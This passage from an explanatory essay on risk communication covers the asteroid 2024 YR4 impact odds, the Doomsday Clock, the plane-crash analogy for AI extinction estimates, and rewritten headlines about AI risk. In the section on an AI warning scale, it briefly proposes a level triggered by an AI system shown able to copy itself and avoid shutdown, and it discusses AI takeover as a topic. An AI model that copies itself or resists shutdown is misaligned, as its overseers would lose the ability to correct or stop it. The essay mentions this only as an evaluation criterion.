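| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | As "1 in" | Out of 100,000 |
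|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% | 83 | 1,200 |
| 7 February | 2.3% | 43 | 2,300 |
| 17 February | 2.6% | 38 | 2,600 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 32 | 3,100 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 67 | 1,500 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 360 | 280 |
| 23 February | 0.005% | 20,000 | 5 |

Over those weeks, astronomers learned the asteroid's path more precisely, but the path itself hardly changed. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes Earth, the chance of a collision is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. One more observation may shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, and the chance then drops to almost nothing. While the estimate was rising, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained that the rise was an expected result of learning more about the orbit.

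The later drop doesn't show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong. If astronomers found 1,000 asteroids, each with a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, about 969 of those chances would fall to zero and 31 would rise to 100%.

In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) found that reporters often asked why the probability of impact kept changing. NASA said little at first to avoid overdramatising a risk that would probably vanish. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss, and to explain that more observations were coming. Borzych judged that most of the coverage was factual. In the worst error he describes, a newspaper redrew an amateur's fairly accurate map of the strip where the asteroid might land, extending it across several countries that weren't on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake.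 The favourable verdict deserves some caution because NASA was reviewing its own work.

*NASA massively lowers impact risk of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* reported the good news that the odds of impact had fallen to 1 in 360, but its headline still used a frightening term. "City-killer" describes the possible damage fairly well, though it is much easier to remember than the odds.

On 24 February, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance of an Earth impact at 0.004%, and the asteroid fell from level 3 to level 0 on the Torino scale. The chance of it hitting the Moon kept rising, reaching 4.3% by June. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that observations from February 2026 rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

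In 2005, Brian Marsden, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, proposed a different safeguard, which was to ignore any object that astronomers had tracked for less than a hundredth of the time left before the possible impact. This rule would not have prevented the alarm over 2024 YR4. When the asteroid reached level 3, astronomers had tracked it for about 33 days with 2,885 to go, a ratio of just over 0.011, which is above Marsden's cutoff of 0.01.

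### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, and a board of experts normally decides each January how close to midnight to set the hands. In January 2026 the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

The Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight is not a probability. The board that sets the Clock doesn't calculate the time from a forecast, and midnight has no precise definition or date. In 1991 the Clock stood at 17 minutes, 12 times as long as 85 seconds, but this doesn't mean that the danger has grown twelvefold.

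Reading the Doomsday Clock as a measurement of risk is misleading, as the Cuban Missile Crisis shows. President Kennedy thought the odds of war were high, but the Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight because the crisis ended before the Bulletin could respond. Taken literally, the Clock would mean that the world was much safer in October 1962 than it is now.

The board also considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI together, so a change in the time may have little to do with AI. A fair headline would be "Experts say global dangers have grown", with their reasons underneath.

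### What an AI warning could borrow

Several features of the asteroid system would work for AI. A public body could publish, in advance, the conditions under which it would warn people. It could describe the likelihood and the damage separately, give a date, say what evidence it expects next, and announce the all-clear as prominently as the warning. The climate panel's practice of defining its terms for likelihood would also work, if writers put the numbers beside the words. The Doomsday Clock is less useful as a model, though it gives journalists a yearly occasion to ask whether things have got worse.

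A Torino level for AI would need data that nobody has, so if a committee put AI at level 6, people would argue about who had chosen the committee. On the day the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, three separate centres put it at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, whereas the XPT's AI specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight.

Talking about an asteroid also doesn't change its path, whereas a warning about AI may lead governments to act and so reduce the risk. If forecasters then lower their estimate, the public may conclude that the warning was false.

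A scale based on things people can observe would be easier to defend. One level might require an independent evaluator to show that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. This was among the most useful tests in the 2023 study of worried experts and sceptics. Another level might depend on deaths or financial losses AI had already caused. Harford notes that we may learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones. The scale would measure warning signs, while forecasters would estimate the probability of extinction.

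### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

Writers often explain a 10% risk of extinction by comparing it to a 10% chance of a plane crash. In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. After Hubinger's post, Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

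The Axios comparison to a Boeing plane shows well how people normally treat such a risk. Nobody would sell tickets for that plane, and regulators would ground it. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because passengers can refuse to board, while everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk from AI with or without their consent. The comparison also has Boeing describing future aircraft, which matches Hubinger's worry about future AI.

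The comparison with aviation makes the number look much better founded than it is. Aviation engineers work from millions of flights, tests of each part and investigations of past crashes, whereas Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement. The "half the engineers" in the 2023 essay came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which only 162 of 738 respondents answered the question that produced the 10%. A differently worded question in the same survey had a median answer of 5%, and both questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

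A flight also lasts hours, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. A passenger who skips a flight can usually take another, but if AI development stopped, there might be no other way to get some medicines as soon.

The argument for caution holds even if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, instead of 10%. Fatal accidents happen on roughly one in several million commercial flights, so a plane with a 1 in 260 chance of crashing would be more than ten thousand times as dangerous as an ordinary one, and people would still refuse to board it. A fair version of the plane analogy would have the engineers disagree about a kind of aircraft that has never flown, with crash estimates ranging from 1 in 260 to more than 1 in 10.

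### Jobs, children or extinction

Some campaigners think it is better not to mention extinction at all. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. They found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

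Trippenbach and colleagues note that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, but few people can picture a takeover by machines. The 1983 film *The Day After* did move the public with a story about nuclear war, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many viewers could still remember bombed cities.

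The test only ranked messages against one another, so the extinction message could come last and still persuade many people. It also took place almost a year before the extinction debate reached the mass media. The researchers, who work in advocacy and campaigning, wanted to know what would make someone sign a petition or contact a politician, rather than what would give them an accurate picture of the risk.

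An accurate account of AI risk has to include extinction, because Hubinger, Hinton and many of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey take it seriously. A briefing that covered only jobs and chatbots would misreport their views. It could also lead to the wrong laws, since a voter worried about jobs may support retraining schemes that do nothing to keep a powerful AI under control.

Davila Montenegro argues that protecting people now is compatible with investigating severe future risks, and a writer can describe both kinds of harm. He asks editors to explain near the top of a story whether an alarming claim comes from an experiment, a forecast or an imagined scenario. He also asks them to disclose the speaker's interests without treating those interests as proof of bad faith. He is just as critical of reassurance without evidence.

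A worried friend who asks about extinction deserves a direct answer, which might be, "Nobody knows how likely it is. Most AI researchers think it probably won't happen, but plenty of them think the chance is too high to ignore. They're mainly afraid of future systems much more powerful than the chatbot on your phone." This is less comforting than "don't worry", but the friend won't feel deceived after reading the next headline.

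### Two headlines rewritten

CBS News' headline about Hubinger's post was *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A more accurate one would be:

> Anthropic researcher's personal estimate: over 10% chance future AI kills everyone by 2036

- **"Personal estimate"** shows that the number is one employee's judgement, not a measurement or a company forecast.
- **"Future AI"** restores Hubinger's view that present models are low-risk.
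- **"By 2036"** supplies the missing deadline. "Within the next decade" would also be accurate, but it goes out of date if people share the story years later.
- **"Kills"** replaces "could kill", because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that it becomes able to. The percentage already expresses the doubt. In a headline without a percentage, "could" should stay.

The line beneath could add that forecasting panels give lower figures.

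The Associated Press's headline about the president's remarks began *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. It could become:

> Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a 'hoax'; many AI researchers take them seriously

The new version names the event Trump was talking about instead of the broader "AI risks". It keeps "hoax" in quotation marks because the accusation is the news. The second half adds what researchers believe, which readers can't learn from the accusation alone.

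The figure in "half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance" isn't for extinction alone, so it belongs in the story, where the reporter has room to define it, rather than at the end of the headline.
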